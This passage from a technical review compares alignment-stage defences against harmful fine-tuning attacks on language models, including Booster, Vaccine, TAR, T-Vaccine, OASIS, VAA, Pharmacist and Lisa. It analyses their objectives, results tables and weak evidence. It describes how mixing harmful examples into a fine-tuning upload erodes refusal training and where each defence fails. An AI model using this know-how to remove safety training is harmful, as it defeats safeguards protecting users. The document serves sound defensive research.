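where ℓ_i and ℓ_o are the losses on the two examples. Nguyen and colleagues derive a token-by-token version of this formula to explain why flatness helps. If i and o are both film reviews, neither gradient has shrunk and learning proceeds as before. If both are harmful, both gradients are smaller. Halving each of them cuts the effect of one example on the other to a quarter.

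However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that small harmful gradients can still add up over many updates. AdamW weakens the defence further because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. In a mixed upload, the ordinary examples largely determine that estimate, so the harmful gradients stay relatively small. In an entirely harmful upload, AdamW would scale the small gradients back up, and the weights would move about as far as in an undefended model. Each step would still lower the harmful loss by less, but only in proportion to the smaller gradient.

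### Low harmful loss in a model that refuses

One finding surprised Huang and colleagues. Safety training would be expected to make harmful answers less probable and so raise the harmful loss. Ordinary SFT did this, but Booster hardly did:

| Alignment step | SFT: alignment loss | SFT: harmful loss | Booster: alignment loss | Booster: harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.284 | 1.582 | 1.284 | 1.582 |
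| 1,000 | 0.308 | 2.287 | 0.323 | 1.572 |
| 2,000 | 0.119 | 3.017 | 0.146 | 1.582 |
| 4,000 | 0.056 | 4.227 | 0.053 | 1.638 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 3.920 | 0.019 | 1.736 |

Both models learned the safe answers almost perfectly. The Booster model's loss on harmful answers ended close to the pretrained model's, so by this measure it still predicts harmful text well. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the Booster model gave each token of a harmful answer a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 21% before alignment and 2% for the SFT model.

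The model nevertheless refuses, with a harmful score of 1.9 after fine-tuning on a clean SST2 upload, against 1.3 for SFT. A low loss on harmful answers is compatible with refusal because the loss scores each token given the earlier tokens of the harmful answer. A model can give a refusal nearly all the probability at the first word and still predict the rest of a harmful answer well once it has the opening words, which would produce both a low average loss and a low harmful score. Huang and colleagues did not break the loss down by position, so this explanation is untested.

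Booster's objective suggests why the harmful loss stays low. Plain SFT raises that loss to a point from which it can fall quickly, and Booster's added term penalises such steep points. Huang and colleagues conjecture, more loosely, that smoothing the harmful loss changes how far training on safe answers carries over to harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues expect the alignment loss to keep the harmful loss high while the added term keeps it flat, but the harmful loss is not high in Booster's own figures.

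Under attack with p = 0.1, the SFT model's harmful loss started high and dropped sharply, while the Booster model's started lower and declined slowly. After 2,000 steps, the SFT model's harmful loss was much lower than the Booster model's. The SFT model's harmful score was still climbing, whereas the Booster model's had risen little. Booster therefore slows the learning of harmful answers without removing the ability to produce them, which fits Rosati and colleagues' definition of weak resistance.

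### Comparison with TAR

TAR also simulates attacks during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it about a month before Booster's first release, for models whose weights anyone can download. TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training. At each step, it runs several sampled fine-tuning attacks on the model, measures a safety loss on the attacked models and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. Like Booster, TAR avoids differentiating through the attack. A second loss, computed on harmless text, keeps the model's general abilities and internal representations close to those of the starting model.

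Huang and colleagues reduce TAR to a single simulated step so that the formulas can stand side by side:

- TAR, simplified: minimise f̃(w) − λh(w − α∇h(w))
- Booster: minimise f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

In the TAR formula, f̃ is the loss that preserves general abilities, and h is the entropy of the model's predictions on harmful data, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Booster uses the loss on safe answers for f and the cross-entropy loss on harmful answers for h.

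The larger difference is that TAR's second term rewards a high value of h after the attack, while Booster's rewards a small drop in h during it. Suppose h is measured the same way for both methods, and a simulated step lowers it from 4.0 to 3.0 in one model and from 1.7 to 1.6 in another. TAR's term favours the first model because its h is higher after the step. Booster's term favours the second because its h fell by only 0.1. If the first model's h kept falling by 1.0 per step, it would be below the second's after two more steps. The full version of TAR can penalise this kind of decline because it simulates attacks of many steps, while Booster simulates only one step.

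Huang and colleagues first tried a term similar to TAR's, which maximised the cross-entropy loss on harmful data after the simulated step. Training became unstable, the harmful loss grew very large, and the model ended up repeating a single word in response to any prompt. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep raising it by making the harmful answers ever less probable, whatever this does to the rest of the model. Booster's term measures the gap between the harmful loss before and after the step, so raising both equally does not improve it.

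This failure is a good reason to avoid maximising cross-entropy, but it is not evidence against TAR, because Tamirisa and colleagues had already rejected that loss. They did so partly because it can diverge, and they also found that it raised the simulated attacker's loss for the first few steps but left it low later on. To restrict knowledge about weapons, they instead maximised entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size. After 750 training steps, this hindered the simulated attack from start to finish. For refusals, they used a third loss, based on preferences between pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues did not include TAR in their main experiments, so their paper does not show which method protects better.

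### Main results

In the standard test with Llama2-7B and SST2, Booster had a harmful score of 8.3 at p = 0.1, against 28.3 for Vaccine and 33.7 for SFT. On the 1,000 test prompts, this means 83 unsafe answers instead of 283 or 337. Fine-tune accuracy was almost the same for all three, at 93.2, 93.7 and 93.1. The harmful scores at other fractions were:

| Harmful fraction p | SFT | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
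|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

Here all the methods start at nearly the same low score with a clean upload, so Booster's advantage comes from resisting the harmful examples. Moving to p = 0.1 raised Booster's score by 6.4 points, compared with 27.0 for Vaccine and 32.4 for SFT. In Vaccine's own main test, by contrast, most of its advantage over SFT was already present with a clean upload. Booster's protection weakens as the attack grows, and its score tripled between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. Huang and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of alignment-stage defences.

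Booster's advantage seems to come from how it uses harmful examples, not just from having access to them. RepNoise also trains on harmful data but did barely better than SFT, and Vaccine, which uses no harmful data, did better than RepNoise. Huang and colleagues chose Vaccine's perturbation size from five candidates, so a poor setting doesn't explain why Booster beat it. In one test, Booster needed as few as 50 harmful examples.

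The gains extended to two newer models:

| Model and task (p = 0.1) | SFT: HS | Vaccine: HS | Booster: HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 64.3 | 45.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 25.5 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 23.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 37.9 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Booster had the lowest score of the three in every row, though on GSM8K with Llama2-7B it was only one point below Vaccine. In a separate comparison in the same paper, labelled as using the same model, task and harmful fraction, Vaccine scored 3.7, Booster 6.4 and SFT 14.8. The SFT score matches the one the paper reports elsewhere for p = 0.05, so some of these results may come from a weaker attack.

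The gap between the two methods was wider on the other customer tasks. On news classification (AGNEWS), Booster scored 7.1 and Vaccine 25.2. On AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, Booster scored 36.7, only four points better than SFT's 40.7. This is the most worrying result in the paper for a provider whose customers want assistants rather than classifiers. The AlpacaEval job trained for about 7,000 steps instead of 2,000, which gave the harmful examples more steps to affect the model. Its ordinary examples may also have contributed, because they train the model to answer all kinds of requests at length. Huang and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

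Nguyen and colleagues provide an independent check. They noticed that some examples in earlier work appeared in more than one of the alignment, attack and evaluation sets, so they built three separate sets and averaged over three random seeds. With SST2 and p = 0.2, Booster had a harmful score of 14.3, against 36.3 for SFT and 44.2 for Vaccine. Booster's large advantage on SST2 therefore does not depend on the overlap, whereas Vaccine's advantage over SFT disappeared.

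Booster's result on AlpacaEval was again weak, at 36.9 against 39.5 for SFT in a single run. On GSM8K at p = 0.2, Booster did very well with Qwen2-7B, at 2.2 against 14.5 for SFT, but less well with Gemma2-9B, at 22.1 against 32.1. The very low score that Huang and colleagues reported for Gemma2-9B at p = 0.1 evidently did not hold under this stronger attack and different test setup.

### Combining Booster with Vaccine

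Vaccine changes how the model computes the alignment loss, and Booster adds a separate term based on harmful data, so a provider can use both. Huang and colleagues wrote the combined objective as

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of f_ε(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖)],

where f_ε is the alignment loss with the perturbation ε added to the embeddings. The harmful term does not contain ε, so the worst perturbation is the same as in Vaccine alone. Each training step needs four forward and backward passes: Vaccine's two on alignment data, and two on harmful data to obtain g and g′.

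The test of Vaccine and Booster together used only 500 alignment examples. For an upload of 1,000 examples, the harmful score was 60.2 with Vaccine, 26.6 with Booster and 23.8 with both. Averaged over five upload sizes, adding Vaccine to Booster lowered the harmful score by 3.9 points and accuracy by 0.7 points. The combination had the lowest harmful score at every size, but its improvement over Booster was much smaller than Booster's improvement over Vaccine. Using fewer alignment examples appears to have raised the harmful score by more than the combination lowered it, since Booster alone scored 8.3 in the standard test with 5,000.

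In September 2026, Akram and colleagues tested a nearly identical procedure under the name VaccineBooster. They present the value of combining the methods as an open question, although the Booster paper had already reported a test of the combination. Their main addition was to measure the content of the answers separately from whether the model refused. They scored content with OpenAI's moderation service, which rates each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

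They aligned Llama2-7B with each method, then fine-tuned it on 500 examples, all of them harmful. Every model refused all ten test prompts before the attack. Afterwards the results were:

| Method | Moderation score | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 2 of 10 |
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 3 of 10 |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 5 of 10 |

The combined method produced the safest content but refused less often than Booster alone. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing the embeddings affects which words the model chooses, while Booster's term preserves its tendency to refuse. A model can produce safe content without refusing if it answers a harmful prompt vaguely or misunderstands it, as the Vaccine model did with Russian roulette. The harmful score in Huang and colleagues' test is also based on content, and it was lower for the combined method.

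The evidence for a trade-off is very weak. Akram and colleagues initially ran each configuration once, without a fixed random seed. When they repeated the VaccineBooster run with identical settings, the model refused four prompts instead of two. They estimate needing about forty prompts per method to confirm a gap between refusal rates of 50% and 20%. On Fisher's exact test, the probability of a difference at least as large as five refusals against two arising by chance is p = 0.35, and for five against four it is p = 1.00. The moderation score varied less, at 0.315 and 0.329 in the two runs, so the finding about content is somewhat firmer than the one about refusals.

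Varying the strength of each part only partly supported the separate roles proposed for them. Raising the embedding perturbation ρ from 2 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.329 to 0.221, but there was no steady trend at smaller values. Raising λ, which sets the strength of Booster's term, from 0.0001 to 0.1 left the number of refusals between three and four. If that term were what preserved refusals, strengthening it should have preserved more of them.

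The settings also differ from those of the original methods. Akram and colleagues gave every layer its own perturbation of length ρ, whereas Vaccine's layers share one limit. Their default λ was 0.001, compared with Booster's usual 5, and Huang and colleagues had found that λ = 0.1 worked hardly better than leaving out the added term. Different learning rates and training lengths make these values hard to compare, but the model labelled "Booster alone" may have been close to an ordinary SFT model. The test included no undefended model to compare it with.

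## The case for choosing layers, directions and data more carefully

Vaccine perturbs every layer of the model, and both Vaccine and Booster give every alignment example the same weight. Several later methods also train against a simulated disturbance, but change which layers they perturb, the direction of the perturbation, or which examples the model learns from. Their developers argue that Vaccine and Booster failed on harder tests because they were poorly targeted, so those failures do not show a limit of alignment-stage defence in general.

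### Perturbing fewer layers

T-Vaccine, the method in *Targeted Vaccine*, perturbs and trains only a few layers at each step. To support this approach, the researchers first tested Vaccine's perturbation on different numbers of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, always starting from the first layer. Perturbing about 20 layers gave the lowest harmful score after the attack, 14.6, compared with 23.75 for all 32. They also measured how strongly the loss on harmful answers responds to each layer's output. This gradient was relatively small in the last ten layers, so they concluded that those layers matter little for safety and that perturbing them does damage.

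Vaccine's layers share the limit ρ, so perturbing fewer layers in this experiment also meant perturbing each of them more. If all the gradients were equal, each layer's shift would be ρ/√32 with 32 layers and ρ/√20 with 20, which is 26% larger. The lower score could therefore come from sparing the last layers, from perturbing the early ones more, or from both.

T-Vaccine does not simply perturb the first 20 layers. It draws layers at random, with probabilities that depend on harmful data. Let n_k be the norm of the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the output of layer k. The probability of drawing layer k is

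π_k = n_k / (n_1 + … + n_K),

so a layer with a norm of 6 is three times as likely to come up on a given draw as a layer with a norm of 2. Alignment then runs as follows:

1. Every 200 steps, compute n_k for all layers on a batch of harmful data and update the probabilities.
2. At each step, draw eight layers and freeze the rest.
3. Run a batch of alignment data forward and backward, and compute Vaccine's perturbation for the eight layers, with ρ as their joint limit.
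4. Run the batch again with the perturbations in place, and update the weights of those eight layers only.

The method uses the 200 harmful examples only to choose layers, not to train the model. It still occasionally chooses layers with a small norm.

On SST2, T-Vaccine had a lower harmful score than Vaccine at every harmful fraction:

| Harmful fraction p | SFT | TAR | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
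| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 14.4 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 35.7 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 0.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

All four start near zero with a clean upload, so the differences come from how well they resist the harmful examples. Fine-tune accuracy averaged 92.0 for T-Vaccine, 91.6 for Vaccine and 94.4 for SFT. T-Vaccine therefore kept Vaccine's accuracy but did not recover what Vaccine had lost relative to SFT.

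The gains were larger on the other two tasks. At p = 0.1, T-Vaccine cut the harmful score from Vaccine's 27.5 to 9.6 on AGNEWS and from 34.3 to 18.0 on GSM8K, with almost the same accuracy as Vaccine. On other models, T-Vaccine helped more where Vaccine's harmful score was higher. It lowered the score from 34.1 to 25.6 with Gemma-2-2B, but by less than a point with Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B, where Vaccine's score was already below 5. The comparison did not include Booster.

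It is hard to tell how much of this comes from choosing the right layers. The researchers used ρ = 3 for T-Vaccine and ρ = 2 for Vaccine. With equal gradients, each of T-Vaccine's eight layers would shift by 3/√8, or about 1.06, compared with about 0.35 for each of Vaccine's 32. T-Vaccine therefore changes which layers are perturbed, but also how far each one shifts and which weights are trained. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises a similar objection to Antibody, whose alignment stage changes both the objective and the number of passes over the data. Drawing T-Vaccine's eight layers with equal probability would show whether the harmful gradient is a useful guide, but the T-Vaccine paper does not include this comparison.

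T-Vaccine's harmful score also varies erratically with its settings. As the perturbation size ρ rises from 1 to 6 in whole steps, the score is 14.8, 16.2, 15.0, 19.8, 10.6 and 16.6. No sensible account of perturbation size predicts that pattern, and without repeated runs or error bars it looks like noise of several points. If the diagnosis is right, sampling more layers should eventually raise the harmful score, but it stayed between 14.2 and 15.8 from 8 layers to 17, the most tested. Every setting in the paper still beat Vaccine's 23.75, and the worst, with only five layers, scored 20.4.

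### Turning the perturbation away from harmful gradients

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OASIS* that the perturbation directions in existing alignment-stage methods often conflict with harmful gradients, so that training helps the model acquire the harmful features it is supposed to suppress. They instead project the perturbation to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the harmful gradient.

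A little linear algebra shows why this might help. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and v a perturbation. To first order, the perturbation changes that loss by g·v. If g·v is negative, the harmful answers become more probable. An orthogonal projection in the usual sense subtracts the part of v that lies along g:

v⊥ = v − (v·g / g·g) g.

If g = (3, 4) and v = (1, −2), then g·v = −5, so the perturbation would lower the harmful loss. Since g·g = 25, the projection adds 0.2 × (3, 4) to v, which gives (1.6, −1.2). Its dot product with g is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so to first order the perturbation no longer changes the harmful loss.

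Like T-Vaccine, OASIS also concentrates its training on safety-critical layers, which it selects adaptively. In tests on four language models, with SST2, GSM8K and AGNEWS as the user's task, Tang and colleagues report a harmful score about 60% lower than that of competitive baselines, with stable task performance. If that is a relative reduction, a score of 25 would fall to 10. The figure is for projection and layer selection together.

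There is good reason to doubt that the diagnosis applies to Vaccine, which trains the model to answer safely despite the perturbation. A shift towards harmful answers is arguably the most useful one to train against, because the attacker's data will push the model in that direction. Projection would remove the harmful component, but Sheshadri and colleagues added it on purpose and got better results against some jailbreaks. Tang and colleagues could reply that the problem is what the weights learn from such training, and that a model can learn harmful features while being trained to resist them.

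The remedy cannot work for the step that Booster simulates, because that step lies along the harmful gradient and the projection would remove it entirely.

Separate evidence suggests that direction matters for safety in general. *AsFT* (2026), which proposes a defence for the fine-tuning stage, takes the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model as an "alignment direction". Safety largely held when the weights moved along this direction but broke quickly when they moved at right angles to it. This agrees with the earlier finding that the size of embedding drift is a poor guide to harm. But AsFT's direction is a difference between two models, not a harmful gradient, so the result provides little evidence about whether OASIS projects away the right direction.

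### Training harder on what the model forgets

Some alignment examples may need more protection than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this by repeatedly checking a model's answers to its alignment prompts during fine-tuning. They counted an example as forgotten if the model answered it safely before fine-tuning but unsafely at any later check. On SST2, the model forgot about twice as many examples at p = 0.1 or 0.2 as with a clean upload, and many of the same examples were forgotten in all three runs. The forgotten examples also overlapped substantially across SST2, GSM8K and AGNEWS at p = 0.1.

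The vulnerable examples often belonged to types that were underrepresented in the alignment data, and their loss was more sensitive to changes in the weights. Chen and colleagues infer that ordinary training neglects these examples because it minimises the average loss, so the larger group of sturdy examples dominates the gradient.

VAA first splits the alignment data based on which examples a model forgets. To find these, the provider fine-tunes an aligned model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 10% harmful data mixed in, and records which alignment examples the model forgets. Alpaca stands in for the customer's data, which is reasonable because of the overlap between tasks.

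Alignment then starts again with two groups, vulnerable and invulnerable. Let ℓ_i(w) be the loss on safe answers in group i. The objective for that group is

F_i(w) = (1 − μ)ℓ_i(w) + μℓ_i(w + ε_i), with ε_i = α∇ℓ_i/‖∇ℓ_i‖.

The vector ε_i is a sharpness-aware minimisation step of length α, computed on the group's own loss. The constant μ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its weights change. VAA minimises the larger of the two F_i, which is called group distributionally robust optimisation.

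A small sampler selects which group to train on, starting with probability q_i = 0.5 for each. At every step it draws a group, computes F_i, multiplies q_i by exp(ηF_i/q_i) and rescales both probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if η = 0.1 and it draws the vulnerable group with F = 2, the multiplier is exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, and the group's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.60. If it had drawn the other group with F = 0.5, that group's probability would have risen only to about 0.52. The harder group therefore comes up more often until the model has learned it about as well as the other. Dividing by q_i compensates for less frequent updates to the probability of a rarely drawn group.

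At p = 0.1, the results on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Customer's task | SFT: HS | Vaccine: HS | Booster: HS | VAA: HS | SFT: FA | VAA: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| AGNEWS | 33.1 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 21.1 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 31.1 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.5 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 40.1 |

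VAA had the lowest harmful score on all four tasks and matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on each. It was also the only defence in the table to improve on SFT with AlpacaEval, though only by 3.4 points. On SST2, however, VAA's harmful score was 12.9 points below SFT's at p = 0.1 and already 10.8 points below with a clean upload, a pattern similar to Vaccine's in its original test. VAA therefore mostly reduces the forgetting that comes with any fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues count as a strength.

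In Chen and colleagues' ablations, removing the grouping gave a harmful score of 26.4 on SST2, about halfway between SFT and the full method, so the weight perturbation and the grouping seem to contribute about equally. Training on the vulnerable group alone gave 29.3, and training on the invulnerable group alone gave 34.0, slightly worse than SFT. Sampling each group in inverse proportion to its size gave 28.6, worse than ignoring the groups altogether, so the adaptive sampler appears to be essential. Swapping a random 10% of examples between the groups raised the harmful score by only about one point. The groups also carried over to another model. When they reused the Llama2 split with Qwen2.5-7B, they got 22.1 after five passes, against 33.1 for SFT and 30.3 for Booster.

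Booster did much worse here than in its own paper, where it scored 8.3 on SST2. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of tasks such as GSM8K, but that does not explain the poor result on SST2. A better explanation may be their attack, which trained all the weights instead of small LoRA matrices, at a learning rate of 0.00003. With about 6.7 billion weights, a single AdamW step can be up to roughly 0.00003 × √(6.7 billion) ≈ 2.5 long. If they kept Booster's default simulated step of 0.1, it was only a twenty-fifth as long as the longest such step. In that case, VAA may have beaten Booster because Booster's settings did not suit the attack.

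### Selecting the alignment data beforehand

A provider can also choose which examples to align on before applying any defence. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, argue that large alignment sets contain many examples that are poor in quality or have little to do with safety, and that these weaken the defence while lengthening training. Their selector gives each example a score z_i and turns the scores into weights, γ_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_j). It looks for the scores that solve

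min over z of f(w*(z) − α∇h(w*(z))).

Here w*(z) is the model after training on the weighted alignment data, and h is the loss on a small harmful set. The loss f measures how well the model gives safe answers to the same prompts. The selector thus favours data that leave the model safe even after a simulated harmful step. Each round has five parts:

1. Start from a model that has had 200 steps of ordinary alignment.
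2. Take one gradient step on ten alignment examples, weighted by γ_i.
3. Take a simulated harmful step from there.
4. Compute the gradient of f at the resulting point.
5. Adjust the scores and return the model to its starting weights.

The score z_i rises in proportion to γ_i(a_i − ā), where a_i is the product of example i's gradient with the gradient of f, and ā is the batch's weighted average of these products. An example therefore moves up the ranking when learning from it would do more to restore safe answers after the harmful step than the batch's weighted average. Liu and colleagues drop the second derivatives that a full calculation would need, so the harmful data affect the scores only through the point at which step 4 takes the gradient.

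They used the selector to keep 5,000 of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails, aligned Llama2-7B on them with five methods and fine-tuned it on GSM8K at p = 0.1:

| Alignment method | All data: HS | Random 5,000: HS | Pharmacist 5,000: HS | All data: FA | Random 5,000: FA | Pharmacist 5,000: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| RepNoise | 67.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
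| Booster | 61.4 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Vaccine | 52.0 | 57.3 | 53.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| T-Vaccine | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12.2 |

Pharmacist's subset gave lower harmful scores than a random subset of the same size with all five alignment methods, by 1.1 to 3.8 points. The claim that it also beats the full dataset holds for SFT, RepNoise and T-Vaccine but not for Booster and Vaccine, whose harmful scores rose by 2.0 and 1.8 points. The abstract cites only the gains for RepNoise and T-Vaccine. Accuracy improved over the full dataset with all five methods, probably partly because alignment was shorter, since a random subset also raised accuracy with four of them.

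On other models, Pharmacist roughly matched the full dataset with Gemma-2-9B but did worse with Qwen2.5-7B, where its harmful score was 57.6, compared with 54.1 for the full dataset. Its sensitivity to settings raises the same worry as T-Vaccine's. The default simulated step, α = 0.1, gave a harmful score of 61.3, but the neighbouring values of 0.01 and 0.5 gave 65.6 and 65.9, no better than random selection. With no harmful step, the score was 64.3. If the selection worked because it simulated the attack, a range of step sizes should have helped.

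A comparison between two alignment datasets is stronger evidence that data matters than the selector's results are. Liu and colleagues repeated the SFT test with RepNoise-Refusal, a set of 5,018 examples. With a clean upload, the harmful score was 2.3, against 57.5 for the full BeaverTails set, and at p = 0.1 it was 19.1 against 62.5. No selection method in the table had nearly as large an effect. The difference between the datasets may also explain much of the gap between plain SFT's clean-upload scores in the Vaccine and Booster papers. On RepNoise-Refusal, Pharmacist's selection of 2,500 examples had the same harmful score as the full set, 25.9, averaged over five harmful fractions.

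Like Liu and colleagues, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* argues that earlier defences overlooked the original alignment data, but the two groups disagree on how to choose those data. Liu and colleagues tested TaskVary, a selection method drawn from that paper, which keeps the alignment examples least similar to the customer's data. It scored 78.2 in their SFT test, much worse than random selection, even though it requires the provider to know the customer's task in advance.

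### Compatibility and independent evidence

The complaints about layers and direction are compatible, and OASIS addresses both. T-Vaccine uses the size of the harmful gradient to decide which layers to perturb, while OASIS uses its direction to decide how to perturb, and a provider could do both. Data selection is a separate step that can come before any of these methods. Combining Pharmacist with T-Vaccine gave the lowest harmful score in Liu and colleagues' table, 51.3. This was only 0.7 points below Vaccine on the full dataset, which suggests that the separate gains are not additive.

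VAA is harder to reconcile with OASIS. VAA perturbs the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on safe answers, without checking that direction against harmful gradients. If such perturbations often led the model to learn harmful features, VAA's version without grouping should have struggled to beat SFT, but it did beat SFT, with a score 6.5 points lower. The conflict that Tang and colleagues describe may still weaken the defence somewhat, and projecting VAA's perturbation would test this directly.

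VAA and Pharmacist take conflicting approaches to the alignment data. Chen and colleagues found that a model needs both the common, sturdy examples and the rarer, fragile ones, which VAA calls vulnerable, while Pharmacist discards more than half of the data. It selects examples that help with a small validation set. If common kinds of prompt dominate that set, Pharmacist may discard the fragile examples. But it would keep them if they help most after a simulated harmful step, which they may. Counting how many fragile examples remain after Pharmacist's selection would show whether it keeps them.

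The main gains reported for all four revisions come from the researchers who proposed them, and three of the four papers share authors. Five of T-Vaccine's six authors also wrote Pharmacist. One of the five, Tiansheng Huang, is the lead author of both Vaccine and Booster, so the criticism of Vaccine's choice of layers comes partly from its inventor. Another, Li Shen, also co-wrote VAA. OASIS has no author in common with the other three, so its use of selected layers gives some independent support to the idea behind T-Vaccine.

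The retest of T-Vaccine in *Pharmacist* is therefore a check by largely the same team, and its results are less favourable than the original paper's. On the full BeaverTails data with GSM8K, T-Vaccine did worse than Vaccine, scoring 54.6 against 52.0 (lower is better), whereas the original paper had T-Vaccine ahead by 16 points on the same model and task. T-Vaccine was ahead by 4.9 points on the random subset and 2.5 on the selected one. The two papers used different alignment data, and SFT's high score with a clean upload shows that the full BeaverTails set was poor. Even so, T-Vaccine's advantage shrinks or reverses with the alignment data, so it is weak evidence about which layers matter.

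Huang and Shen also co-wrote *Panacea* (2025), which tested SFT, Vaccine and RepNoise at p = 0.1. With enough fine-tuning steps, the attack still broke all three, and the paper concludes that acting before fine-tuning is probably not the best way to counter the attack.

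## The case for defending during or after fine-tuning

A fine-tuning provider receives the customer's data, chooses the training settings, runs the job and can examine the finished model before the customer uses it. A defence that acts during or after the job can use this access and control, while one built into the model beforehand cannot. The provider has to run a fine-tuning job anyway, and it can choose a method other than plain SFT.

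Critics of early defence see several weaknesses in the hardened checkpoint, the saved weights from which every customer's job starts. Nguyen and colleagues describe its protection as static, so it may fail if a job is longer or uses a higher learning rate than the provider planned for. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment-stage methods easily overfit to the provider's harmful examples and often produce weights that are a poor starting point for learning new tasks. They also consider the methods hard to apply to a model that already has safety training, because the methods search for new safe weights. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues concede that alignment-stage defences may face less predictable attacks because these defences assume so little control over the service, but still think the approach deserves more research.

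Many of the same people work on both alignment-stage defences and later ones. Tiansheng Huang, the lead author of Vaccine and Booster, also led the work on Lisa, a fine-tuning-stage defence, and on Antidote, which repairs finished models. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Huang co-wrote, divides fine-tuning-stage defences by how they work. Some, including Lisa, keep the model close to the aligned one. Others look for harmful examples or words in the uploaded data and stop the model from learning from them.

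### Lisa: practising refusals during the customer's job

During the customer's fine-tuning job, Lisa alternates between stretches of training on the uploaded examples and stretches on the provider's alignment data, so the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the task. Ham and colleagues got their best results with Lisa when they gave 10% of the steps to alignment data and 90% to the customer's data.

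Lisa also adds a proximal term, which penalises distance from w₀, the weights at the end of the previous stretch. In its usual form, the objective for each stretch is

min over w of ℓ(w) + (κ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on the current data and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is κ(w − w₀), which pulls the weights back more strongly the further they move. If the loss falls at a steady rate s in some direction, the pull balances it at a distance of s/κ. For s = 20, the weights would settle 2 units from w₀ with κ = 10, but 20 units away with κ = 1.

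The pull is the same whether harmful or ordinary examples move the weights, so Lisa can be expected to slow both kinds of learning. The Booster paper's results for Llama2-7B at p = 0.1 fit this expectation:

| Customer's task | SFT: HS | Lisa: HS | Booster: HS | SFT: FA | Lisa: FA | Booster: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.7 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 93.2 |
| AGNEWS | 30.7 | 16.8 | 7.1 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
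| GSM8K | 14.8 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 14.3 | 36.7 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 45.2 |

Lisa was less accurate than SFT on all four tasks, and much less safe than Booster on the two classification tasks. But Lisa and Booster had almost the same average harmful score (15.0 and 14.6), because Lisa was far safer on AlpacaEval. Lisa was also far safer on AlpacaEval in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues at p = 0.2, with a harmful score of 11.4 compared with 36.9 for Booster.

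This is the best evidence for Lisa, since AlpacaEval is the closest of the four tasks to the work of a general assistant. A plausible explanation is that the AlpacaEval job is unusually long. Booster affects only the starting point, and the model moves further from it as training goes on, while Lisa returns to the safe answers throughout.

### Antibody: giving suspicious examples less weight

Antibody (ICLR 2026) is designed to reduce the influence of harmful examples without limiting what the model learns from ordinary ones. It changes both alignment and fine-tuning. During alignment, Nguyen and colleagues add two terms to the usual loss on safe answers.

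One is the flatness term, which is Booster's penalty with a strength that varies from step to step. Let a be the gradient of the alignment loss and s the gradient of the sharpness of the harmful loss. With Antibody's default settings, the strength works out as

λ = max(0, 5 − (s·a)/(s·s)).

If the two gradients are at right angles, λ is 5, which is also Booster's default. λ is smaller if an ordinary alignment step would already flatten the harmful loss, which makes s·a positive, and larger if the step would make the harmful loss steeper. For s·s = 1, λ is 3 when s·a is 2 and 7 when s·a is −2.

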